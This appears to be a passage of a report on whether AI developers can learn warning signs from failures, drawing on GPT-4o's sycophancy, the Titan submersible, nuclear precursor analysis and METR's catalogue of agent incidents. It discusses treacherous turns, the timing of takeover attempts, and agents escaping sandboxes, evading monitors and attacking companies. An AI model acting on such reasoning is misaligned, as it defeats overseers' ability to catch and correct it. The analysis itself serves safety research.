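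Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector developed on simple cases works on serious ones, and that a company would want evidence that it does before doing something as expensive as pausing a deployment. They do not claim that such a detector will fail.

This is probably the best case for the validation argument in AI. However, the well-understood examples of deception that researchers lack need not be harmful. If a company caught a model lying to its engineers in a closed test and could establish why it lied, that would be as useful for validation as a disaster.

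The argument is also weaker against the kind of indicator that Leveson recommends. A company that finds that test runs meant to be separate share a folder should fix the problem, whatever share of companies with that problem later have an accident. That share matters more when the sign is only correlated with failure, or when responding to it is expensive.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a good test of both arguments because the company published an unusually detailed account of what it knew beforehand and what it changed afterwards.

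Developers train a model partly with reward signals, which are scores that favour some kinds of reply over others. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This would fit Turner's account, since several small changes, none of them alarming, together weakened a safeguard.

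Before the release, the model did well on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating made-up facts), but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. The user trial was favourable too, and the only contrary sign was the unease of some expert testers. Nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

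The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the testers. That is easier to conclude in hindsight, because the testers' unease was an indicator with no known hit rate or false-alarm rate. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. It had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the previous May, so even a complete record of the testers' reactions would have been little evidence of how reliable their unease was.

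Three days after the rollout began, something was clearly wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage until it could complete the rollback.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models already discouraged it. Part of the reason is that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where flattery matters more than it does in tasks like spreadsheet work. OpenAI wrote that it had not seen as much of this use even a year earlier and had not treated it as a main concern.

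OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence was only qualitative. In August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, where lower is better. This result is less convincing because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to score well with the grader. An early measurement on real conversations is more reassuring, as the newer model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

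OpenAI then repeated the process for related dangers. In October it created tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for replies to users who might be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results of these tests for the version of GPT-5 released in August, before the tests existed.

| Test (higher is better) | August model | October model |
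|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

OpenAI deliberately built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the figures make the August model look very bad and seem to exaggerate the improvement. The failure rate fell by about 95% on the emotional reliance test and 90% on the mental health test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, in real use, replies that fell short of the company's standards fell by about 80% and 65% respectively. Those are still large improvements, and OpenAI made both subjects part of its standard testing for future releases.

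In September 2026, OpenAI was still building some safety benchmarks around conversations in which existing models had not yet given ideal responses, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI therefore learned many of the signs it checks for before a release from earlier models' failures.

This case shows that a leading AI company does learn indicators from failures, but not that it has to. OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy, so they did not need a failure to think of it. They also did not need a validated warning sign, because a sycophantic reply is itself the unwanted behaviour and, as Smith and colleagues point out, researchers can readily measure it. OpenAI could have built the test in March, but the failure gave it a reason to prioritise it.

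### Learning at the users' expense

If developers learn what to measure from failures in use, their users become test subjects. Most of them never agreed to this, and some are vulnerable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same was true in April, that would be around 350,000 people. A chatbot that validates their doubts and encourages impulsive acts could be dangerous for them. Not all of them would have used the updated model, but finding a missing test through even a few days' exposure on this scale puts many people at risk.

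One response is to ask for volunteers. OpenAI said it would sometimes add a trial phase before launch for people who chose to take part and give feedback. This is fairer, but volunteers may not resemble the users most at risk.

A better reply is that investigators can learn the same lessons from near misses, without the harm. In McGregor's example, aviation authorities record a small cockpit fire as an incident if the crew puts it out quickly, and as an accident if it burns someone while they are putting it out. Investigators can learn the cause of the fire either way. McGregor reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and partly credits the industry's habit of recording and analysing both kinds of event. The industry also learned from many fatal crashes over those decades, so the figure does not show how much safer flying would have become by studying near misses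 alone.

Near misses could help with validation too, because they add cases from which to estimate a hit rate. This works only if they have the same causes as serious failures and people report them. Wei and Heim note that a voluntary reporting system meant for learning will not work if people fear that their reports will lead to fines, and suggest that governments may need one system for learning and another for holding companies to account.

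Someone also has to recognise the near miss. OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem with its GPT-4o update during a trial with few users, who were probably already receiving sycophantic replies.

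## The view that the first serious failure would come too late to learn from

People can learn from a failure only if they are still able to change what they do next. OpenAI was able to after its sycophantic update, which it rolled back. Some researchers think the worst failure of an advanced AI system would leave people unable to do so. If they are right, using past failures to identify warning signs might work for years and then stop working when it was most needed.

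### From trial and error to the treacherous turn

People have learned to cope with epidemics, wars and car accidents largely by trial and error, because these disasters have happened many times and always left survivors who could learn from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this approach cannot work for dangers that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People would have to anticipate such dangers and pay to prevent them without having seen one happen. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but the only safe way to find out was to work it out before the test.

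Bostrom's list of such dangers included a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to which its makers had mistakenly given harmful goals. At that stage he was arguing about how severe such a failure would be. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he added an argument about how an AI might behave beforehand, which he called the treacherous turn. A system with a goal its developers would never allow would cooperate while it was weak, because misbehaving would get it shut down or retrained. Once nobody could stop it, it would no longer have a reason to cooperate and would pursue that goal. Until then, its record could look just like that of a system that shared its developers' aims.

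The number of incidents might even fall steadily before a disaster. Bostrom imagined early systems causing accidents through incompetence and more capable ones causing fewer, leading people to conclude that smarter systems were safer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, built on these ideas. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment (making an AI system's aims compatible with human survival and interests) right on the "first critical try". He thinks the problem could be solved with enough attempts, but that people won't get them. For decades, most neural networks relied on a complicated function called the sigmoid, which worked badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually found that a far simpler function worked much better. They had decades to find it because a bad neural network did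 little harm. Yudkowsky expects that alignment also has simple solutions, but that people will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids when they make the first critical try.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Severity: an AI system could cause a failure from which nobody could recover.
2. Severity: developers will at some point run a system capable of causing one.
3. Change in conditions: everything they know by then will come from systems and settings in which failure was survivable.
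4. Change in conditions: safeguards that worked in those settings may not work in the new one.
5. Concealment: a system whose aims conflict with its developers' has a reason to hide this until it can succeed.
6. Conclusion: the first failure that clearly reveals the danger may be the first critical failure.

### How much carries over from safe trials

Severity alone is a weak reason for alarm. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since they could not learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. The argument about AI therefore also depends on failure being reasonably likely, and most of the support for that has to come from the premises about conditions and concealment.

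Yudkowsky's best example of a change in conditions is NASA's Mars Observer, which he describes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). The probe launched in 1992 and went silent 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that small amounts of fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, understood the physics very well, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers on Earth. But no test on the ground reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. A change in conditions can therefore be enough to defeat careful testing, even when the system being tested isn't deceptive.

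The problem is worse if a system conceals its intentions. Yudkowsky compares testing such a system to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by first lending them ten. Both an honest person and a patient thief would return the ten dollars. Repeating the test a thousand times would not help, because the thief can tell a small loan from a large one. A system that reasons well will likewise know whether it could get away with taking over.

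Carlsmith's counterexample to the Mars Observer probe is the moon landing, a complicated feat that people got right the first time. He says people generally manage this by practising in less dangerous settings that are similar enough to the real one. The two cases suggest that the outcome depends on how similar the practice is and whether anyone understands the remaining differences. Yudkowsky thinks developers understand the inside of an AI system far less well than NASA understood space.

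The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky often slides from saying that people must succeed on the first critical try to saying that they can learn nothing beforehand. Yudkowsky denies holding the second view, and wrote in 2022 that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Both sides therefore agree that people can learn something from experiments, but they disagree about whether it will be enough, and neither has a measurement that could settle the question. It would be useful to test whether safeguards developed on one generation of models still work on the next, although this would not test a system able to take over.

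### The Titan submersible

Yudkowsky and Soares expect some people to reply that researchers will see early warnings. They respond with the story of a submersible called Titan in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The tourism company OceanGate used Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Deep-diving submersibles usually have steel or titanium hulls, but Titan's was mainly carbon fibre. When critics said the hull would fail, OceanGate answered that it was monitoring the hull. Titan had eight acoustic sensors to detect tiny cracks and 16 strain gauges to measure how much the hull deformed under pressure.

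In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told senior managers that the design was unsafe. He warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring was not enough, because a hull can collapse within milliseconds. He refused to authorise dives with people on board until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. Two months later, outside experts wrote to the company to warn of disaster.

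On 15 July 2022, people on board the submersible Titan heard a loud bang as it came up from the wreck of the Titanic. The strain readings changed permanently, but OceanGate kept diving. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded, killing all five people on board, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warning signs are of little use to people who have no theory of what the signs mean and don't know what to do about them. They think AI companies are in the same position.

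The official investigations support the outline of this story, but several of their findings complicate the lesson. One is that the hull that imploded was Titan's second. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026), OceanGate found damage in the original hull in 2019 and rebuilt the submersible. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) reports that, between finding the damage and rebuilding, OceanGate made two scale models using new materials and methods, and that both imploded or nearly did so at less than 3,000 metres.

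Before anyone died, one OceanGate hull had cracked and two models had failed. The company blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and changed its method again, building the second hull from five one-inch layers glued together. It never tested a hull or model of this kind to the breaking point. The new method left some wrinkles in place and added gaps in the glue.

OceanGate nevertheless based its acoustic alarm on the sounds that the older hull and models had made. Thirty cracking sounds in one dive would set off a yellow warning, and 50 would set off a red one, which required the pilot to abandon the dive. The company expected a worn-out hull to become gradually noisier until it sounded like the earlier ones. This safeguard failed because conditions had changed. After the bang, the sensors picked up some activity, but never the kind that would set off an alarm.

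The strain gauges did better. OceanGate plotted their readings against time, which made dives hard to compare because strain depends on depth and the descent speed can vary between dives. The NTSB plotted the same readings against depth. Up to and including the dive with the bang, strain rose in a straight line as Titan went deeper. On the next three dives, some gauges showed a curve in roughly the first 500 metres, probably because some of the hull's glued layers had separated. Near the surface, those layers responded to the pressure independently, but at greater depth they behaved much like an intact hull.

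The NTSB investigators knew in hindsight which dive to examine. But plotting strain against depth is close to a standard way of studying materials, and a bend in a line that has always been straight is a fairly obvious reason to stop. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the July readings probably showed a hull on the verge of collapse. That may be too strong, because Titan returned to the depth of the Titanic twice more that month and reached 2,954 metres on a third dive. The NTSB thinks the hull must have been damaged further after the second of these dives, perhaps while it stood outdoors in freezing weather or while a ship towed it about 2,900 nautical miles. The Canadian investigators think damage probably built up with each dive, and that manufacturing, storage and transport may also have contributed. In either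 case, the strain readings showed damage but not when the hull would fail. The monitoring system worked only during dives, and in 2023 Titan went no deeper than 10 metres before its final descent, so OceanGate had no new readings from a deep dive.

### An indicator without the will to use it

Titan had a useful indicator, but OceanGate did not analyse it properly and had no theory of how this kind of hull fails. The company could have developed at least part of that theory by crushing scale models, without endangering anyone.

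OceanGate also lacked the will to stop. After the bang, staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. Rush looked at the readings and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens". The U.S. Coast Guard's investigators found that the company should have analysed the data and acted on it during the 2022 expedition, according to NewsNation's *Titan submersible disaster was ‘preventable,’ Coast Guard says*. They also described a culture of downplaying, ignoring and even falsifying safety information. The Canadian investigators found that power dynamics within the company had made it harder to manage risk. A mature theory of carbon fibre might not have changed Rush's mind, but an inspector with the authority to keep Titan out of the water could have stopped the dives without persuading him.

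Titan is therefore better evidence that a company can receive several warnings and fail to use them than that nobody can find indicators in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experts understood submersibles well enough to predict the problem and to explain it afterwards. They argue that AI is in a worse position, because if a superintelligence killed everyone and people could go back a week, they still would not know what it had been thinking. If OceanGate misread its instruments despite having a mature science to draw on, AI developers could easily do the same with much less understanding.

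That is a reasonable inference about misreading signs, but the Titan case cannot support the premise about concealment, because a damaged hull cannot deliberately hide its damage from inspectors.

### Whether there has to be a first critical try

Carlsmith asks what conditions would create a first critical try. He focuses on the first time that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, because from then on people's safety would depend on the systems' motives rather than on limits to their abilities. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

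| Who could take over | What it would take | Carlsmith's view of how to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Several agents together | They all try, and manage to coordinate | Harder, since people may need some agents to restrain others. Preventing coordination would help |
| Many agents acting separately within a short time | Each seeks power at around the same time, perhaps during a war | Harder still, because agents could do this without communicating |
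| Many agents acting separately over a long time | People fail to contain each case before the next | Easier than over a short time, since people have longer to notice and respond |

In the slowest of these scenarios, people would get warnings almost automatically. If one agent escapes from a company in January and an unrelated one escapes in July, the first escape warns people of the danger and gives them six months to recover and fix whatever allowed it. But a single agent that could take over alone might give no warning.

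The table also suggests what developers could measure before any takeover attempt, such as the number of unmonitored channels through which agents can communicate, or the number of essential services that people could no longer run without agents. Neither measure requires knowing an agent's goals. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over. He thinks this will probably be harder to ensure for a group of systems if development continues unabated.

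### Whether weaker systems will fail first

In reply to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Sam Marks made the main argument for expecting warning shots, which is that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it. Developers would then have some chances to catch them and learn. Carlsmith also thinks people might catch systems attempting to take over.

The chance that the first serious failure would come too late to learn from depends partly on how long AI systems wait before trying to take over. Carlsmith points out that the ability to take over is a matter of degree, so there may be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. If the first system to try has a 20% chance of success, the attempt fails four times out of five, and people get a very clear warning if they notice it. If the first system to try has waited until its chance is 95%, they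 get a warning only one time in twenty.

A system might have good reason not to wait. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own may not be running for long. If it has a 20% chance of succeeding now and would have a 95% chance in two years, but only a one in five chance of lasting that long with its aims intact, then waiting gives it a 19% chance overall (0.2 × 0.95). It does slightly better by trying now if success is all it cares about. But if it expects its successors to share its aims, it can leave the attempt to them and has little reason to act early. A model might also overestimate its abilities and try too soon, which would make a warning more likely.

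One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether an AI system attempting a takeover would also find it hard to succeed on the first try. It would, and this is a reason for hope. But another reader replied that the system only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponents, as in a war, and doubted that a failed attempt would lead people to permanently prevent later ones.

Many weaker systems already misbehave, but people disagree about what their behaviour means. Yudkowsky and Soares mention laboratory experiments in which researchers induced models to try to kill their operators. Nobody can say how much of this was role-play, so engineers will be tempted to dismiss each case. The engineers may usually be right, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that being usually right isn't good enough when a single mistake could be fatal. If models increasingly recognise tests, researchers may stop seeing the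 clumsy misbehaviour even though the underlying tendency remains.

Even a clear warning may have little effect. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several incidents in the preceding nine months that received little lasting attention. In one, a Chinese state hacking group used Anthropic's coding tool to do 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. In another, an attacker used two companies' models to steal hundreds of millions of records from the Mexican government. In both cases people misused AI, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would turn against its developers. A closer precedent was the Anthropic model that broke out of its test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to, but the company reported this deep inside a 244-page document. The essay suggests that an incident is more likely to register if it makes a good story and someone with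 authority says it matters, neither of which has much to do with how dangerous the incident was.

### Whether another clear warning will come

Many people noticed when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who investigated the breach, wrote in August that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. Cotra felt that, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

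Cotra reasons that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and could easily have been stealthier if they had also been trying to evade human investigators. Cotra thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. The deployment could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed more of its work to AI. Future agents might hide their actions better, and companies might fix the problem only superficially, so Cotra is not sure that another warning as clear as this one will come in time.

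This is an informed personal judgement, and the "halfway" figure was not calculated. Cotra's six months refers to the hidden deployment. Some readers took it to mean that AI could take over within that time, and objected that most ways of doing so, such as a robot uprising or advanced nanotechnology, would not be available by then. A takeover would need several further steps, and people might notice any of them. The objection is only partly reassuring, because Cotra's concern is that those steps would be harder to see.

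More warnings became public over the following weeks. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, shows that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported that models had acted against real targets during tests. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked a software service two months before the Hugging Face breach, and independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over a German programming wiki in May and June.

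These disclosures are evidence against the idea that July was unique. They are weaker evidence that people will get clear warnings in time, because the wiki and software service incidents came to light only months later. Outsiders exposed the wiki activity because it had left public traces, and a hidden deployment inside a company might not leave any.

The July warning also had more effect than the earlier ones. By late August OpenAI had locked away the model involved and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. In September two members of Congress announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that companies should make models more capable at a slower pace. Even if Cotra is right that no later warning will be as clear, people could still avoid a first critical failure by acting on this one.

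## Do small failures foretell large ones?

A company can learn from near misses instead of disasters only if the two have the same causes. In that case, it can count its small failures, fix their causes and expect fewer large ones. Otherwise, it may fix hundreds of small problems and feel safer without becoming any less likely to have a disaster.

### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich used an insurance company's data to study about 50,000 workplace accidents. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers still use a triangle that shows these figures in layers, with the major injury on top.

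The triangle combines two claims. One is that mild accidents outnumber severe ones in a regular proportion. The other is that both kinds have similar causes, so preventing the 300 will also help to prevent the 1. The proportion could be right even if the causes were unrelated. For example, a family might burn toast 300 times for every time a pipe bursts, but burning less toast would not make a burst pipe less likely.

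Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the original data are not available. Later research is divided. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) cites one study that found different causes for mild and severe accidents and another that found the same causes. Many researchers have found regular proportions between minor and serious accidents, but a study of health care found no fixed ratio. Fred Manuele, a prominent critic, argued that fatal accidents often happen without warning from minor ones.

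Yorio and Moore studied records from more than 25,000 American mining sites between 2000 and 2012 and found that a mine with more injuries and no-injury accidents in one year was more likely to have a death the next year. They included years in which a mine had no accidents, so they avoided the mistake of studying only failures. Support for the triangle's shape depended on how they graded injuries. When they used the number of working days lost, milder injuries were steadily weaker predictors of a death, as Heinrich's theory implies. According to ISHN's *The safety triangle*, this pattern disappeared when they used the mining regulator's categories of severity.

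Small failures therefore gave some information about large ones. But the researchers did not test whether the two had the same causes, and left that for future work. A badly run mine, for example, might have both more crushed fingers and more roof collapses. An inspector could still use the injury count to choose which mines to visit. The mine's manager could not rely on it in the same way, because thicker gloves would reduce the count without making the roof any safer.

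One response is to sort near misses by the harm they could have caused. Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality* describes such a proposal from the Campbell Institute, which argues that only some no-injury accidents could have led to a serious injury or death. A hammer that falls from a scaffold onto an empty pavement could have, but a stumble on a flat floor usually couldn't, even though both would count equally among Heinrich's 300 no-injury accidents.

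### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent inquiry under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Leveson was one of its 11 members.

The inquiry distinguished personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls and cuts, from process safety. It defined process safety as the prevention of leaks, spills, equipment malfunctions, excessive pressures and temperatures, corrosion, metal fatigue and similar conditions (quoted in EHS Today, *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership*). BP had greatly reduced its personal injury rates before the explosion. The Baker Panel found that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that process safety was acceptable (quoted by CBS News). The US Department of Energy (2007) concluded that the injury rates had created a false sense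 of confidence.

Suppose, for example, that a refinery records 300 slips and cuts and 30 leaks of flammable vapour in a year, 330 small failures in total. Managers then hand out better boots and gloves but put off replacing old pipes. The next year there are 120 slips and cuts and 45 leaks. The total has halved to 165, but the leaks, which could cause an explosion, have risen by half.

BP's mistake was to count the wrong small failures. Others, such as leaks, may still be useful warnings. Counting only explosions would have been no better because, as the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned, a long time without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well, and it can make people complacent. To choose what to count, managers need some explanation of what leads a refinery to explode.

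### How the US nuclear regulator scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has such an account for reactors. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimate how close an event came to damaging a reactor's core. A review group recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC began it in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident.

The programme starts from reports that plants must file by law. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), almost every plant complies, because the NRC has inspectors permanently on site and the penalties are severe. Screeners discard about 85% of the reports (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). Analysts assess the rest using a computer model of the plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could end in core damage and the probability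 of each failure.

Analysts change the model to match the event. Anything that failed gets a failure probability of 1, while anything that worked keeps its usual probability of failing, since it may have worked partly by luck. They then add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in core damage. An event with a total of at least 1 in a million is generally a precursor, and one with a total of at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant precursor".

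Suppose, in round numbers, that core damage requires three things to go wrong. The plant must lose outside power (a 1 in 50 chance each year), its backup generators must fail (1 in 100), and so must its emergency pumps (1 in 50). The chance of all three is 1 in 250,000 a year. If a storm cuts the power, core damage requires only that the generators and pumps both fail, and the chance rises to 1 in 5,000. The event scores 1 in 5,000 even if the generators start at once.

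NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) applies the method to a storm on 10 August 2020, when high winds damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. Two diesel generators supplied power for about 25 hours, until staff reconnected the plant to the grid. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators bypassed the strainer.

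The analysts gave the loss of power a probability of 1. They treated the strainer as blocked and assumed that nobody could have restored outside power within 12 hours, since the first line came back only after about 23 hours.

| What else would have had to go wrong | Chances in a million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Both diesel generators fail, and so do both high-pressure cooling pumps | 230 | 35% |
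| Both generators fail. A pump and the portable generators work, but staff cannot vent the containment building | 94 | 15% |
| Both generators fail. A pump works, but the portable generators fail | 61 | 10% |
| Both generators fail. A pump works, but staff do not declare the long power cut that would bring in the portable equipment | 48 | 7% |
| All other routes | about 220 | 33% |
| Total | about 650 | 100% |

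Once the analysts allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the average rose to 800 in a million, or 1 in 1,250, with a range of about 100 to 2,000 in a million. Without the portable backup equipment, the figure would have been 7,800 in a million.

The table also shows what the plant should watch. At least two-thirds of the risk came from sequences in which both diesel generators failed, so generator failures in routine tests are informative even if nobody gets hurt. An engineer can trace, step by step, how the failure of this particular equipment could lead to an accident, and Heinrich's triangle provides no such link.

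The number of precursors is a poor measure of danger. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors at American nuclear plants between 2015 and 2024, but two of them, including the Duane Arnold storm, account for about 65% of the total risk. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama has the highest score on the NRC's list of significant precursors. An engineer started it while using a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled so many safety systems that the analysts put the chance of core damage at 40%.

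### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The event began almost exactly like the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later, according to the introduction to *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (2014) by Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day. Babcock & Wilcox made both reactors. The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. One of the company's senior engineers had given such a warning 13 months before the accident.

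The small failure at Davis-Besse did foretell a large one, for a reason that engineers could have understood at the time. The NRC later gave the event a score of 1 in 1,000, but the score alone would not have singled it out, because more than 20 other events in the six years before the accident scored the same or higher. The NRC could tell from the score that the event deserved attention, but to prevent the accident, someone still had to read the details and give operators at other plants better instructions.

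### What the method depends on

Precursor analysis works only as well as the model of the accident. The NRC's crude first models covered four kinds of starting event, such as a loss of outside power, and did little to distinguish one plant from another. According to Sattison, analysts identified 28 precursors in the 1990 reports but listed another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or that they had too little information about. They didn't have models for individual plants until they analysed the events of 1994. In the 1997 reports, they didn't have to leave out any potentially significant events for these reasons.

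Even the modern models rely on judgement. The Duane Arnold analysis used placeholder values for the chances that staff would make mistakes with the portable equipment, and multiplying them by five more than doubled the overall result. Leveson's objection to such estimates is partly valid here, although the NRC has decades of records on generators and pumps, which makes its figures much better than guesses about a new technology. Core damage is too rare for anyone to check the overall result directly.

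Some failures may have no visible precursors. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a problem called bursting in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own settings according to how the machinery responded. During a long calm period, the responses varied too little for a controller to estimate the right settings, so the settings drifted until the controller suddenly began to swing back and forth. The swings then gave it enough information to correct itself. An operator counting small failures would have found none before the first burst, but someone who understood the mechanism could have watched for long calm periods, since they were part of the cause.

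### METR's catalogue of AI agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 small failures in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. METR compiled the list for its assessment of four AI companies in early 2026 and has continued to update it.

METR scores each case on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended limits, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox or using computers it was not supposed to use. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user, discouraging an investigation or choosing a method less likely to get it caught.

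Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The levels run from staying within the bounds of the task, through getting around routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Within each level, an AI model then ranks cases of overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and cases of deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably. METR's approach resembles the NRC's more than Heinrich's in that an incident can score highly without harming anyone.

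Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it.

That is reassuring about these 44 cases, but an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. The counts also can't be used to calculate a rate, because of how the cases were selected. METR chose the 18 that seemed most interesting from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its own tests. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models, which probably reflects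 how much Anthropic publishes. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

### Shared causes and surface resemblance

Calling these incidents precursors requires specifying the larger failure they might precede. One candidate is the outcome METR was assessing, a rogue deployment that people cannot shut down. For that to happen, an agent would probably have to escape the limits on where it can run, obtain computing power and passwords, avoid detection, and survive attempts to stop it.

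An agent that breaks out of a sandbox to look up the answers to a test has taken the first of these steps. Its aim may be trivial, but an agent with a worse aim could escape the same way. Such an escape shares part of its causal path with a rogue deployment, much as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did with the accident at Three Mile Island. The same is true when an agent finds a password it should not have or gets around a monitor.

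An agent might tell its user that it has checked its work when it hasn't. A rogue agent would probably lie too, but this lie has not given the agent any new access or defeated any safeguard. In that respect it is more like a slip on the refinery floor. METR's chart can highlight the incidents whose severity approached what a minimal rogue deployment would require, which helps to separate the two kinds of incident. But even a severe incident may not share a cause with a rogue deployment, so someone has to examine how each incident happened.

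The harder disagreement is about motive. The misbehaviour METR found was mostly aimed at getting through hard tasks, not at gaining lasting power. One interpretation is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed, and that more capable agents will respond to the same pressure by hiding larger failures. If so, even an agent's lie about checking its work is an early sign of that larger deception. The other interpretation is that a dangerous agent would behave well until it could succeed in gaining power, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, and so might have fewer small failures than a harmless one.

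The catalogue cannot settle this, because it records what agents did, and the same act can have either cause. Researchers might learn more by changing a model's training so that it stops lying about its work, then checking whether it also becomes less likely to evade monitors. If it does, that would be evidence of a common cause. If the evasion continues, the number of lies would be as poor a guide to serious danger as BP's injury rate.

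### What an AI version would need

A company could adapt the NRC's method by treating an agent's escape from its sandbox as the starting event and estimating how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. The figures below are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

| Step | Agent that is not trying to hide | Agent that is trying to hide |
|---|---|---|
| It escapes from the sandbox | 1 | 1 |
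| The monitor misses it | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| It obtains a password that lets it run elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| It survives the company's attempt to shut it down | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| All four | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 0.015 (about 1 in 67) |

The same escape is 150 times more dangerous in the second case. An analyst would have to calculate and report both columns, because the incident alone may not show which kind of agent was responsible.

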